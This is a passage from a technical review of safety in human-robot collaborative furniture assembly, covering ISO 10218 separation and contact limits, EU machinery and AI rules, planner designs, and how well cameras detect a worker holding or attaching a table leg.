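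Making physical safety independent of the robot's beliefs causes unnecessary stops. The planner can reduce them by choosing jobs that keep the arm away from the person, so the robot's beliefs still affect how much work gets done.

### What the standards now require

The main international standards are ISO 10218-1, for the robot, and ISO 10218-2, for the complete installation built around it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) replaced the 2011 editions of both in February 2025.

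The detailed rules for working without a fence used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. ISO has moved most of them into part 2, and The Robot Report lists requirements for robots intended for collaborative applications among the changes to part 1. The old document, ISO (2016), is still on sale but due for revision, and ISO abandoned one project to revise it. According to *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards institute DIN, work on a successor, ISO/AWI 15066-1, began in June 2025. It will cover only how much contact the human body can tolerate.

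Part 2 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". In ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the parts being handled and the program as well as the arm. The same Baxter might be safe while it carries a table leg and unsafe while it carries the foot with the nail. An engineer assessing the table-building robot must therefore consider every movement the program could produce. An adaptive planner can produce very many, which is another reason to set fixed limits that don't depend on the planner.

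The standard applies to workplaces with adult workers and no public access. It does not cover the hazards of a robot driving around, so the mobile robot that fetched parts for the insect hotel would need further rules.

Part 2 sets requirements for three ways of working without a fence. In hand-guided control, the person moves the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it cannot reach a person while still moving. In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but its force and pressure must stay below set limits. A robot can also stand still under power while a safety function checks that it does not move.

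### How far away a moving robot has to stay

Part 2 includes a mandatory annex on the separation distance. In the 2016 document, the distance is a sum of six terms:

`S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr`

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
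| *Sh* | how far the person gets while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| *Sr* | how far the robot gets before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| *Ss* | how far the robot gets while braking | depends on the arm, its speed and its load |
| *C* | how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| *Zd* | possible error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
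| *Zr* | possible error in the robot's own position | depends on the robot |

The first two terms add up to 0.69 m. If the robot brakes evenly, *Ss* adds 0.075 m, for a total of about 0.77 m before the margins for sensing. Those margins can be large because a scanner at ankle height detects legs, and an arm can reach most of a metre ahead of them.

Engineers use 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, when the robot does not measure how fast the person is moving. The person's assumed movement accounts for most of the distance, so slowing the robot helps mainly because a slow arm stops sooner. The table assumes that stopping time falls in proportion to the robot's speed.

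| Robot speed | Stopping time | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Distance before margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.30 s | 64 cm | 12.5 cm | 76.5 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 40 cm | 4.4 cm | 44.4 cm |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.06 s | 25.6 cm | 1.3 cm | 26.9 cm |

The person can move 16 cm in the 0.1 seconds the robot takes to react, however slowly the robot is moving. Two partners holding the same table leg have their hands closer together than that distance plus the margins. A person pressing leg 3 into slot 2 is also too close for the robot to bring leg 2 to the next slot at any useful speed.

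When both partners work on one part, the robot has to stand still or rely on power and force limiting. Standing still is enough for some of the table's assembly, since the left gripper can hold the top motionless while the person attaches a leg. But the right arm would have to wait until the person had moved away, even if the planner had correctly inferred that they were working at another slot.

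### How hard the robot may press

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the safety engineer Matthias Umbreit, describes the two kinds of contact that the limits cover. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand between a leg and the table top, and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move.

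For a clamped hand, the 2016 document allows a force of up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. It also limits pressure to between 190 and 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the part of the hand. Both limits double if the hand is free to move. The pressure limits come from tests in which volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt, so they leave some margin before injury.

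For transient contact, the force limit can be converted into a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring that has to absorb the energy of the impact:

`v = F ÷ √(μ × k)`

Here *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. A hand is stiffer than a chest but has much less mass. With the 2016 document's values and an arm whose effective mass is 12 kg, the speed limit is about 1.35 m/s for a free hand and 0.58 m/s for the chest. The document does not permit the robot to strike the skull, forehead or face, which matters when a person bends over the bench to line up a leg.

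The 2025 standard puts its contact limits in an informative annex, which gives guidance rather than requirements. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, from the Belgian research centre Sirris, points out that the 2016 document set limits without specific guidance on how to test them. ISO has since published test methods.

#### Why the nail defeats the limits

Pressure is force divided by area, so the same push can be harmless or cause injury depending on the shape of the part. The contact areas in this table are invented, and the last column uses the 190 N/cm² limit for the back of the hand.

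| What touches the clamped hand | Contact area | Pressure at 140 N | Highest permitted force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat end of a table leg | 9 cm² | 16 N/cm² | 140 N |
| Edge of a table leg | 0.3 cm² | 467 N/cm² | 57 N |
| Tip of the nail | 0.01 cm² | 14,000 N/cm² | 1.9 N |

With the flat end of the leg, the robot reaches the force limit long before the pressure limit. With the nail, it would have to stop pushing at 1.9 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. An arm needs much more force than this to move a table leg, and a blow from a nail can pierce skin before the arm reacts.

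HCP-ASP's rule against asking people to attach sharp parts keeps the person from handling the foot's exposed nail, but the robot then attaches the foot itself and carries the nail through the space where the person is reaching. An engineer could give the gripper a sleeve that covers the nail until the foot is in place. Otherwise, the robot has to keep the full separation distance whenever it carries the foot, and stop when someone comes closer.

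### How reliable a safety function has to be

These limits protect people only if the functions that enforce them work. Engineers grade a safety function's reliability by performance level (PL), from a to e, or by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level corresponds to a range for the average chance of a dangerous failure per hour.

The 2011 standards required PL d for all safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition of part 2 instead sets a default level for each function, and a designer can depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. ISO's contents list marks the annex with these levels as normative, which makes it binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, although IBF Solutions calls it informative.

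| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop, triggered by a device such as a scanner | PL d or SIL 2 | fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 | fewer than 1 per million hours |
| Emergency stop, triggered by a person | PL c or SIL 1 | fewer than 3 per million hours at PL c |

Part 1 also introduces a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. These usually need only PL b, which allows up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours. Most industrial robots fall into the other class.

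Suppose a designer wants a safety function to rely on a camera program that recognises what the person is doing. Once a minute, the robot decides whether to approach, and it may do so only if the program reports that the person is not attaching anything. One dangerous failure per million hours would then mean one wrong decision in 60 million. The program that Yu and colleagues used, one of the better results so far, was wrong about once in 27 times.

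The comparison is rough, because most of those 27 cases would not endanger anyone. Performance levels also mainly describe how often equipment breaks down, whereas a recognition program can be wrong while working as designed. But such errors make the program harder to certify. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from the records of many identical relays, but a recognition program's errors depend on gloves, lighting and the shape of the parts, so an error rate from one factory may not hold in the next.

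Testing alone cannot easily show that the system is safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, a team would have to run the system for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take a hundred workbenches more than three years of running day and night, and retraining the program would put the result in doubt.

A learned program can still contribute to safety if it can only make the robot more cautious. The certified scanner sets the minimum distance, and the program can add a stop or extra distance when it recognises that someone is attaching a leg. If the program is wrong, the robot either waits unnecessarily or keeps only the scanner's minimum distance.

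### European law on machine learning in safety functions

A robot sold in the European Union must meet the 2006 Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it. A manufacturer can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, because the authorities then presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

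*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 this status only on 7 September 2026. It also repeals the whole list of harmonised standards when the Directive ends, so the presumption lasts little more than four months under the old law. The Commission must list the standards again for the presumption to apply under the new law.

The Regulation treats software as a possible safety component, as the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* explains. It also requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessment body for safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A program that is trained once and then frozen may not count as self-evolving. The system by Yu and colleagues, which adjusts its movement predictions to each user during the work, would more clearly qualify if it controlled a safety function.

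The EU's AI Act was due to apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery, but a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, prevented this. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. The Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including risk management, logging and the reporting of serious incidents. In the meantime, the Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance.

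Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, and the vehicle keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

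Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system intended only for automation, convenience or better performance does not have one. The same camera program could therefore have a safety function if its provider intends it to keep the arm away from the person's hands, but not if the provider intends it only to help choose the next leg, even if the robot's choice of leg in practice determines how close the arm comes to the person.

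This distinction fits the engineers' two layers well, as long as the recognition program has no part in enforcing the limits. A manufacturer who labels the program as automation but relies on it to prevent collisions would avoid the AI rules, but would still have to meet the general safety requirements and would have no certified function for doing so.

### Putting safety inside the POMDP

Yusuf and colleagues instead have the planner decide how much room to leave the person. Their model draws three circles around the worker. The smallest covers the space needed for the current task, the middle one the reach of fully stretched arms, and the largest the area the worker might hit in a fall. The robot estimates the worker's motivation and aggression from the position and movement of the body, shoulders, elbows and hands, and keeps further away from someone who seems aggressive.

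There is a good argument for letting the robot's beliefs about the person set its safety distance. A robot that always stays outside the largest circle around the person loses much of its workspace, and one that stays outside only the smallest can hit someone who suddenly stretches out an arm. A fixed rule also treats a person calmly turning a screw like one about to stumble. A robot that could tell them apart would waste less space and time.

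The trouble is that safety becomes one cost among several. The planner adds up penalties for unfinished tasks, idle partners and short distances, each with its own weight. Yusuf and colleagues write that one of the task penalties will compete with the safety cost. In their sample formulas, when person and robot share a task, the only costs that depend on distance are:

`k₁α₁ × d × h × b + k₂β₁ × (3 − d)`

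The distance *d* runs from 3 at the largest circle to 0 at a collision. The times the person and the robot still need are *h* and *b*, and the other letters are weights the designer chooses. The first part penalises distance, because partners on a joint task should be close together, and the second penalises closeness. If *k₁α₁hb* is larger than *k₂β₁*, the total falls with every step closer and is lowest at a collision.

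The model stops the robot's "move closer" action at the smallest circle, so the robot will not plan a collision. But the person's own random movements can cause one, and with these weights the robot has no reason to back away beforehand. The terms for aggression also drop out during a joint task, when the two are closest. Yusuf and colleagues present the formulas as an example, and a designer could choose weights that avoid this, but the worker's safety would still depend on getting those weights right for every task length.

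The robot also chooses actions by a voting rule that ignores how bad a mistake would be. For each possible state of the worker, the rule gives the best action in that state a vote weighted by the state's probability, and the robot takes the action with the most votes. In the earlier leg example, waiting was the better choice when there was a 25% chance that the worker was attaching a leg, but under this rule moving in would win by 75 to 25.

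The model also makes decisions slowly compared with how fast a person can move. Yusuf and colleagues set the time between decisions to the time the robot needs for its task, which could be seconds, minutes or hours. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the separation distance from the earlier example in less than half a second.

The model has run only in simulation, so there is no evidence yet on whether a robot can judge a worker's aggression from their joints. The estimate could still supplement fixed limits, because a robot that keeps an extra half metre from someone who seems agitated does no harm if it is wrong. It would be dangerous to let the estimate reduce the distance below what the scanner requires.

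### When stopping is not safe

A separate safety layer responds to danger mainly by stopping the arm. This works well when only the robot is holding the part, but stopping can itself cause harm when the person is holding it too.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes in *Physical AI Safety* that, in general, interrupting a physical action halfway can create risks of its own. Designers therefore have to define in advance what state the robot should end up in. In shared assembly, the right state depends on what the robot and the person are holding.

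| Moment of the stop | If the arm freezes | If the gripper opens | Safer exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot holds the table top while the person attaches a leg | the top stays steady | the top falls onto the person's hands | hold still |
| Both carry the side of a chair | the person is still walking and gets a jolt | the person suddenly has the whole weight | slow down smoothly, then hold |
| The person's fingers are caught between leg 2 and the top | the fingers stay trapped | the leg may come loose or may stay wedged | back away along the same path |
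| The robot holds a heavy workpiece while a worker welds | the workpiece stays in place | the workpiece falls | hold still, even without power |

As a general rule, freezing is right in two of the four cases and opening the gripper is right in none. Trapped fingers are the hardest case because the robot has to move to release them, which an ordinary protective stop prevents. The limits on clamped contact reduce the harm but do not end it, since an arm can keep pressing after it stops.

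The 2025 standard addresses several parts of this problem, with requirements for holding position, for loss of power and for moving the arm by hand without its motors, which lets a colleague free someone who is trapped. IBF Solutions also describes a new "normal stop" function, for use at the end of a shift, for example, which should stop the robot without accidentally releasing its load. It is partly meant to keep workers from using the emergency stop for everyday pauses.

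Gill-Lakhowal also separates a hazard from a withdrawn permission. If the person says "no" while the robot is bringing leg 2, nobody is in danger, so the robot can put the leg down on its own side of the bench before stopping. If a hand appears in front of the gripper, the robot has to stop at once. To find gaps in the plan, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. For the table, a team could run this test several hundred times with a dummy hand and a light table top, paying most attention to the seconds when both partners are holding the same part.

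At a few of these moments, the safety layer has to depend partly on what the robot can find out about the person. The robot can always read the state of its own gripper, but it may let go of a chair side only if the person is holding the weight, and whether it should back away depends on whether a finger is in the gap. A wrist force sensor can help with both, but it may not distinguish a trapped finger from a leg that fits too tightly. Designers can avoid part of the difficulty without sensing, for instance by resting the table top on a stand so that nothing falls if the gripper opens. Trapped fingers are then the main case left to plan for.

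## How well sensors can tell holding from attaching

HCP-ASP treats a sensor reading such as "not attaching" as true, while a POMDP requires the reading's error rate. A safety engineer would not rely on the reading in either case. How much the difference between the two planners matters depends on how often the readings are wrong, which researchers have measured mostly on recordings, not at a bench beside a moving robot.

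### What the robot can measure

| Measurement | Where it comes from | What it leaves open when the person has leg 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position | a program estimates the finger joints from camera images | a hand beside the leg may not be gripping it |
| Contact | the distance between the fingers and the part | a light touch looks much like a grip |
| Position and orientation of the part | a printed code, or a program that matches the image to a 3D model | a leg standing loose in a slot looks like a fastened one |
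| Force | a sensor in the robot's wrist or gripper | a hand leaning on the table top also pushes on it |
| The product before and after | a comparison of two images | the answer comes only once the hand is out of the way |

Holding is easier to detect than attaching, but the errors are still substantial. In *Hand-Object Contact Detection using Grasp Quality Metrics*, Nguyen and Cosgun (2025) took recordings of seven people picking up 20 household objects, rebuilt each frame in a grasping simulator, and counted a grasp whenever the simulator computed a grip stability above zero. The method missed 8.0% of the frames in which the person had a stable grasp, and reported a grasp in 15.7% of the frames without one. It used the hand and object positions recorded in the dataset, whereas a robot would have to estimate them from its cameras, which adds further errors.

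The rate of false grasps varied widely between objects, from 3.0% of frames for a large marker pen to 29.4% for a power drill. The marker, the closest of these objects to a slim table leg, had the most missed grasps, at 16.8%. Nguyen and Cosgun suspect that many false grasps occur when the fingers already touch the object but the grip is not yet stable. At the bench, this kind of error would do little harm, because it only warns the robot a little early.

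Overall accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. *Grasp in Gaussians* (2026) used the vision-language model Gemini 3 to mark when a hand touches an object in a video. The hand was in contact in about 97% of the frames, so a program that always answered "contact" would be about 97% accurate. The paper therefore averages the accuracy on contact frames with the accuracy on the others. Gemini 3 scored 0.80 on this measure, and always answering "contact" would score 0.50.

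The same imbalance affects the robot, because a worker's hands are full most of the time. If the worker is holding something in 900 of 1,000 checks and the robot makes errors at the rates Nguyen and Cosgun found, it wrongly reports "not holding" 72 times and correctly reports it about 84 times. Nearly half of its "not holding" reports are wrong, although it missed only 8% of the grasps.

Combining several cues helps detect holding. *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (2026) uses three tests to decide when a person in a recording is holding an object. The first checks whether the thumb and index finger are pinching. The second starts a contact when a fingertip comes within 8 mm of the object and ends it only when the distance exceeds 20 mm, so that small measurement errors do not switch the result back and forth. Both tests failed when the person lifted and carried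 an object whose 3D model was incomplete. The third checks whether the palm and the object move together, and it can extend a contact but never start one. This third test would help the robot track that the person still has leg 3, but it would not detect attaching, because palm and leg move together whether the person is carrying the leg or pushing it into a slot.

### Why holding, aligning and attaching look alike

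To attach leg 3, the person carries it to slot 2, lines it up and screws it in, using the same hand and grip throughout. The only visible changes between lining up and attaching may be a centimetre or two of depth and a turn of the wrist.

Current tracking is barely precise enough to tell holding from attaching. *VICON* (2026), which tracks objects in a person's hand, counts a frame as a failure when the estimated position is off by more than 20 mm or the orientation by more than 15 degrees. These tolerances are sensible for many purposes, but a tracker could meet them and still locate a leg inside its slot when the person is holding it a centimetre above.

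The hand also hides the place where the difference would be visible. *Generalizable Feed-Forward 3D Hand-Object Reconstruction with Coarse-to-Fine Contact Estimation* (2026) grouped test images by how much of the hand or the object the other one hid. On one dataset, every program estimated the hand less accurately when the object hid most of it, but another dataset showed no such trend. Accuracy fell far more when the hand hid the object, and only the paper's own method stayed accurate when the hand covered much of it. That method uses the shape of the grasping hand as evidence of where the object is, so it may help locate leg 3. But a hand closed around a leg has much the same shape whether or not the thread has caught.

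*On the Utility of 3D Hand Poses for Action Recognition* (2024) tested a program that classifies actions in toy assembly from hand joint positions alone. The program often labelled an attempt at an action as the action itself. It also had trouble with "inspect", "rotate", "position" and "remove", despite having plenty of examples of each. The paper suggests that these actions share movements with picking up and putting down. The program recognised 3,157 clips of picking up correctly but confused picking up with putting down in at least 205 others.

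For HCP-ASP, the worst of these errors is a camera result that shows an attachment when the attempt failed, because no later step in its tree corrects a recorded attachment.

### Printed codes on the Baxter's bench

Rizwan's robot avoided most of these problems by relying on printed QR codes, which the volunteers had to keep in the camera's view. Rizwan and colleagues describe a fixed camera that viewed the whole scene and a tracking program that computed each object's 3D position from its code. The system used the same codes to identify parts in the person's hand and to monitor what the person was doing.

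Codes were a reasonable choice for a study of planning, since frequent recognition errors would have made it hard to judge the robot's questions and offers. Codes also distinguish parts that are hard to tell apart by camera, such as legs 3 and 4, which may look identical.

However, Rizwan and colleagues report no error rates for detecting holding or attaching, and they do not describe the rule that turned the positions of codes into "the person is attaching leg 3 at slot 2". A code gives the position of a part, not of a hand, so if the codes are the only evidence, a leg that someone has gripped but not yet moved looks the same as one lying on the bench.

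The instruction to keep the codes visible also removed the hardest case, in which a hand covers the joint. Someone working at normal speed will often cover codes, so the designer has to decide how the robot should interpret a missing one. If the robot assumes the leg is still where the camera last detected it, it will treat a leg the person is holding as available. Codes are also poorly suited to factories because screws are too small to carry them and customers will not want them on their furniture.

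### What programs recognise in recorded assemblies

Without codes, the robot depends on programs that learn from recordings of people at work. Several research groups have published such recordings with every action labeled.

| Dataset | Product | People | A result relevant to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly101 | toy vehicles | 53 | programs often read failed attempts as completed actions |
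| IKEA ASM | flat-pack furniture | 48 | 67% accuracy from body movement, much lower on rare actions |
| ATTACH | cabinets | 42 | 57% accuracy on new people, 30% from a new camera position |
| HA-ViD | industrial assembly | 30 | the best of these programs for two-handed work scores 42.5 out of 100 |
| IMPACT | angle grinder | 13 | programs recognise the finished state well and the moment of change badly |

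Another dataset, IndustReal, contains recordings of 27 people building a construction toy. Its focus is whether a step is complete, which is closer to what a planner needs than the movement itself.

#### Two hands at once

In *ATTACH Dataset*, Aganian, Stephan and colleagues (2023) filmed people building cabinets from 26 parts, using three cameras placed where a robot might watch from. They labelled each hand separately because one hand often steadies the work while the other screws something in. More than half of the frames had more than one label.

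Averaged over the types of action, the best program was right 57.4% of the time on people it had not seen in training and 30.4% of the time from a camera position it had not seen. Furniture always hid part of the person or the action in at least one of the views. These tests used clips already cut to contain a single action. When the program had to detect actions live, its average precision was 29.0 out of 100 on new people and 10.3 from a new position. The results from new positions matter for a camera on a moving robot arm, because its position would change constantly.

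Newer programs do better, but not well enough to trust a single reading. In *Polyphony*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one program on both hands alternately, so that the busier hand did not dominate its learning. They also added descriptions of the verb, object and tool to help it distinguish actions such as screwing a nut onto a bolt and screwing one onto a shaft. At the table, the equivalent is telling slot 2 from slot 3. In *Lag-aware cross-hand alignment for dual-hand action segmentation*, Ziaeetabar (2026) then allowed for the delay between the hands, since the steadying hand often settles before the other begins.

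Ziaeetabar's program scores 42.5 on HA-ViD and 21.8 on ATTACH, compared with 40.4 and 19.9 for Polyphony. The score, F1@50, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed actions and false detections. A detected action counts as correct only if the time it shares with the real one is at least half of the total time the two cover. Both programs could use the whole recording, including what happened after each moment they were labelling.

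A robot can use only the data it has already recorded, so Ziaeetabar also tested a live version on ATTACH. It caught 83.6% of the changes from one action to another, with 0.72 false alarms a minute, or about three in a four-minute table assembly. The median delay for the changes it caught was 1.2 seconds, during which an arm moving at the standards' reduced speed of 250 mm/s travels about 30 cm. These results average over all kinds of change, most of them easier to see than a table leg entering a slot.

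#### New workers and new products

*IMPACT* (Wen, Zaremski and colleagues, 2026) used four fixed cameras and one worn by the worker to record people assembling and dismantling a real angle grinder with professional tools. It tested each program under increasingly unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the F1@50 scores of two of the programs for left-hand actions.

| Test condition | FACT | ASQuery |
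|---|---|---|
| Random split of the sessions | 58.1 | 15.9 |
| New people | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| A different model of grinder | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Trained on the fixed cameras, tested on the worn one | 1.3 | 17.4 |

FACT did well only under familiar conditions, while ASQuery did consistently poorly. The paper's text gives 27.97 as the best left-hand score, which is FACT's result with a different video encoder. That version's score also fell by more than half on new people. The dataset has only 13 participants, so FACT may have learned their individual habits, and a larger dataset might reduce the drop. For now, this is a problem for small, frequently changing batches, because a new product or employee would require new recordings.

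Wen and colleagues also tested whether programs can track the product's state by labelling each component as unassembled, correctly assembled or misassembled. The best program got the final state right 93% of the time, but its F1 score for changes of state was only 0.33 out of 1. A program can score well on state by learning which states last a long time and still miss the brief moments when a part is attached.

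The program also took 8.46 seconds to detect a completed step. In that time, the robot could fetch leg 2 and bring it to the slot that the person has just filled. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at putting the steps in order but took 19.26 seconds. Programs almost never recognised when people were correcting a mistake, such as by taking a part off again. Corrections made up only 2% of the recordings, so the programs had few examples to learn from, but a robot that misses one will still record a leg as attached after the person has removed it.

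### From an action to the state of the table

A correct action label does not identify which of the four legs the person is attaching. Fant-Male and Pieters compared five ways of inferring the current step from a stream of recognised actions. The simplest method moves on to the next step when three readings in a row match it. Others use the typical duration of each action or a neural network.

With perfect action labels, the best method identified the right step 63% of the time for a gear assembly and 83% for IKEA furniture. With labels from a real recognition program, these figures fell to 57% and 48%. The simplest method often got stuck on one step. Another method, which did not model how long actions last, tended to jump to the end of the furniture assembly. All five methods assume a fixed order of steps, but the table can be assembled in more than one order.

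The furniture results suggest that a recognition program's errors do more harm than random ones. When Fant-Male and Pieters replaced 30% of the correct labels with random wrong ones, the simplest method still found the right step 80% of the time. With labels from a real recognition program, which was wrong 33% of the time, the same method found the right step only 40% of the time. A likely reason is that real errors persist. A program that misreads one frame will probably misread the next, which looks almost the same, so three matching readings can all be wrong. The calculation that showed a second look to be so valuable in the POMDP example assumed independent errors, and this result is evidence against that assumption for cameras.

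### Checking what the camera reports against the design

A robot can also reject readings that make no sense for the product, such as a foot attached to a missing leg or two legs in the same slot. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* describes a system for timber-frame walls that plans only from states that have passed such a check.

The system first converts the design drawing into a list of components with their positions, connections and required order. It then reduces the camera image to rectangles that should correspond to timbers. A vision-language model matches these rectangles to the design and lists the components still missing, while a second model removes rectangles that come from clutter. Finally, ten fixed rules correct the list. Some rules add components that must be present because other components depend on them, and others delete unsupported components.

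The test used 400 images of real frames, 100 in each of four settings. The table shows the percentage correct after matching to the design, then after applying the clutter filter and the rules.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude-Opus-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gable wall indoors, tidy | 95 → 95 | 82 → 82 | 71 → 71 |
| Gable wall indoors, cluttered | 89 → 98 | 74 → 83 | 40 → 85 |
| Gable wall outdoors, tidy | 83 → 83 | 48 → 48 | 34 → 34 |
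| Stair wall indoors, cluttered | 74 → 81 | 80 → 85 | 55 → 64 |

Matching to the design helped a lot. When GPT-5 compared the photograph directly with the drawing, it was right only 49% to 60% of the time. The filter and rules improved accuracy in cluttered settings, sometimes by a lot, but did not improve any model's score in the two tidy ones. Outdoors, where strong shadows broke up the timbers in the photographs, more than half of Gemini's answers were wrong both before and after the check. The paper's abstract reports 97% accuracy, which is close to GPT-5's results for the gable wall indoors, but GPT-5's average over the four settings is 89%. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

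The check's main limitation is that it can reject only impossible states, and a better model would not change this. Suppose the person is holding leg 3 upright in slot 2 and has not yet turned it. The leg is in a permitted place, the slot was free and the table top is underneath, so "leg 3 is attached at slot 2" breaks no rule. The system classes every component as installed or uninstalled, with no category for a part that is in position but still in someone's hand. If it counts leg 3 as installed, the robot might release the table top or ask for the foot too early.

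The check would also accept a detection that puts a leg in slot 2 when it is actually in slot 3, because either slot is allowed. The rules that add components can introduce errors too. If the system detects one layer of a beam made of several, it counts all the layers as installed, and if it detects a beam above a window, it infers the posts below. These are good guesses when a person or a pile of tools is blocking the view, but the first is wrong if a worker has put up one layer and gone to fetch the next.

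The experiments did not cover these cases. People partly hid the frame in 29% of the images in the cluttered gable-wall setting and in a smaller share elsewhere. The planner's test was a simulation in which people installed or removed whole components between planning steps, so a part was never half attached. A designer could reduce the problem by having the robot count a part as attached only after the hand has left the slot. The robot would then detect the attachment late, like the insect-hotel robot of Saborío and colleagues, which detects an action only from its result.

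### The measurement that would settle it

The planners need estimates of how often the system reports "not holding" while the person has a part in their hand, how often it reports "not attaching" while they are joining one, and how late its correct reports arrive. The nearest available figures are the 8% of grasps that Nguyen and Cosgun's method missed and the 16% of changes that Ziaeetabar's live program missed. The first figure is for household objects with known positions, and the second covers all kinds of action together. Neither test had a robot in the scene.

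A team could measure these rates at Rizwan's table. A switch in each slot would register when a leg is fully in, and thin pressure sensors on the legs would register when someone grips one. Together, they would record whether a leg is being held or has been attached, without relying on a camera. The participants should be new to the system and free to work as they like, with no codes to keep in view. The robot should be moving, since its arm will sometimes block the camera.

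The team should report sensor errors separately for when the view is open, when a hand covers the slot, and when the robot's arm blocks the view. It should also count how often a second reading repeats the first one's mistake, and give the longest delays as well as the median, because a collision is most likely when the sensor's output is most delayed.

To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of attachments, it would have to detect about 300 in a row. If the person attaches two legs per table, that means 150 tables, or about ten hours at the pace of Rizwan's sessions with speech. Certifying the same program for a safety function would take millions of hours, so this test could settle only which planner to use.

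If the system misses about 1% of attachments even with a hand over the slot, HCP-ASP loses little by treating its readings as correct, because all seven looks on a long branch would be right 93% of the time. At a 10% error rate, all seven would be right less than half the time, and a planner that keeps probabilities would be the better choice, provided that a second look usually corrects the first. If the second look mostly repeats the mistake, neither planner can tell from that camera whether the part is attached. The robot would then need another source of evidence, such as a second camera, a force sensor in the gripper that holds the table top, or a jig with the switches from the experiment built in.

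## Watching the person or asking

When the camera cannot show whether leg 3 is attached, the robot can ask the person holding it. The person also knows what they plan to do next, which no camera can detect. But a question interrupts them, and the robot may mishear the reply or get none. The robot can also stay silent and choose an action that leads the person to adapt or reveals what they want. Rizwan's experiment tested speech at the bench but did not test questions separately from warnings.

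### Volunteers with and without a talking robot

In Rizwan's experiment, 12 women and 13 men aged 23 to 36 built the table with the Baxter. A training session taught them the assembly steps and what interactions to expect. Each volunteer then worked in one session with a robot that spoke and one with a silent robot. About half, chosen at random, started with the speaking robot.

The speaking robot explained that the stamp was too close to the person and asked them to stamp the table top themselves. It asked about a leg in the person's hand, asked for help with the leg it could not reach, and offered to attach the foot with the nail.

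| Measure | With speech | Without speech |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 4.12 minutes | 5.58 minutes |
| Time when neither partner was doing anything | 0.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Time spent on assembly actions | 4.23 minutes | 4.31 minutes |
| Reached for the sharp foot | not given | 60% |
| Reached for the stamp at the same time as the robot | not given | 25% |
| Waited so long that the task seemed unfinished | teams finished the task | 30% |

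The differences in total and idle time were statistically significant, but the difference in assembly time was not. Assembly time with speech exceeds the length of the session, presumably because it adds up both partners' actions, which sometimes overlapped. About three quarters of the time saved with speech came from reduced waiting. The longest waits came at the first step, when neither partner could tell who would use the stamp.

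#### What the silent session left out

The silent robot could not warn volunteers, ask for help or explain itself, and nothing else did this in its place. Volunteers had no information that the foot was dangerous, so a printed label might have protected them as well as a spoken warning. A lamp beside leg 4 might have ended the long wait for the last leg. The experiment shows that a robot needs some way to communicate these things, but it does not show that the robot has to speak.

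The safety comparison is also incomplete because Rizwan gives no matching rates for people who reached for the foot or the stamp while the robot was speaking. In the thesis's model, the robot offers to take over a dangerous part only after it senses that the person is holding it, and by then they may already have touched the nail. Volunteers who heard the warning in their first session would probably have remembered it in the silent one, so the 60% may understate the risk for someone who was never warned.

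The percentages and survey results appear to come from 20 people, not 25. Two of the questions have a mean of 4.65, which is possible with 20 answers on a five-point scale but not with 25. Another has a mean of 4.80 and a standard deviation of 0.41039, which fits 16 fives and four fours. The percentages 25% and 30% also correspond to whole numbers of people out of 20 but not out of 25. If 12 of 20 volunteers reached for the foot, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%.

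Volunteers rated the robot's questions about their intentions 4.80 for making them feel safer than in the silent session. They rated the communication 4.65 for usefulness, but the collaboration overall only 2.45. Some found the robot's attempts to keep its distance excessive. People liked a robot that spoke, but these ratings do not separate the value of its questions from that of its warnings and requests for help.

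### Telling the person what to do

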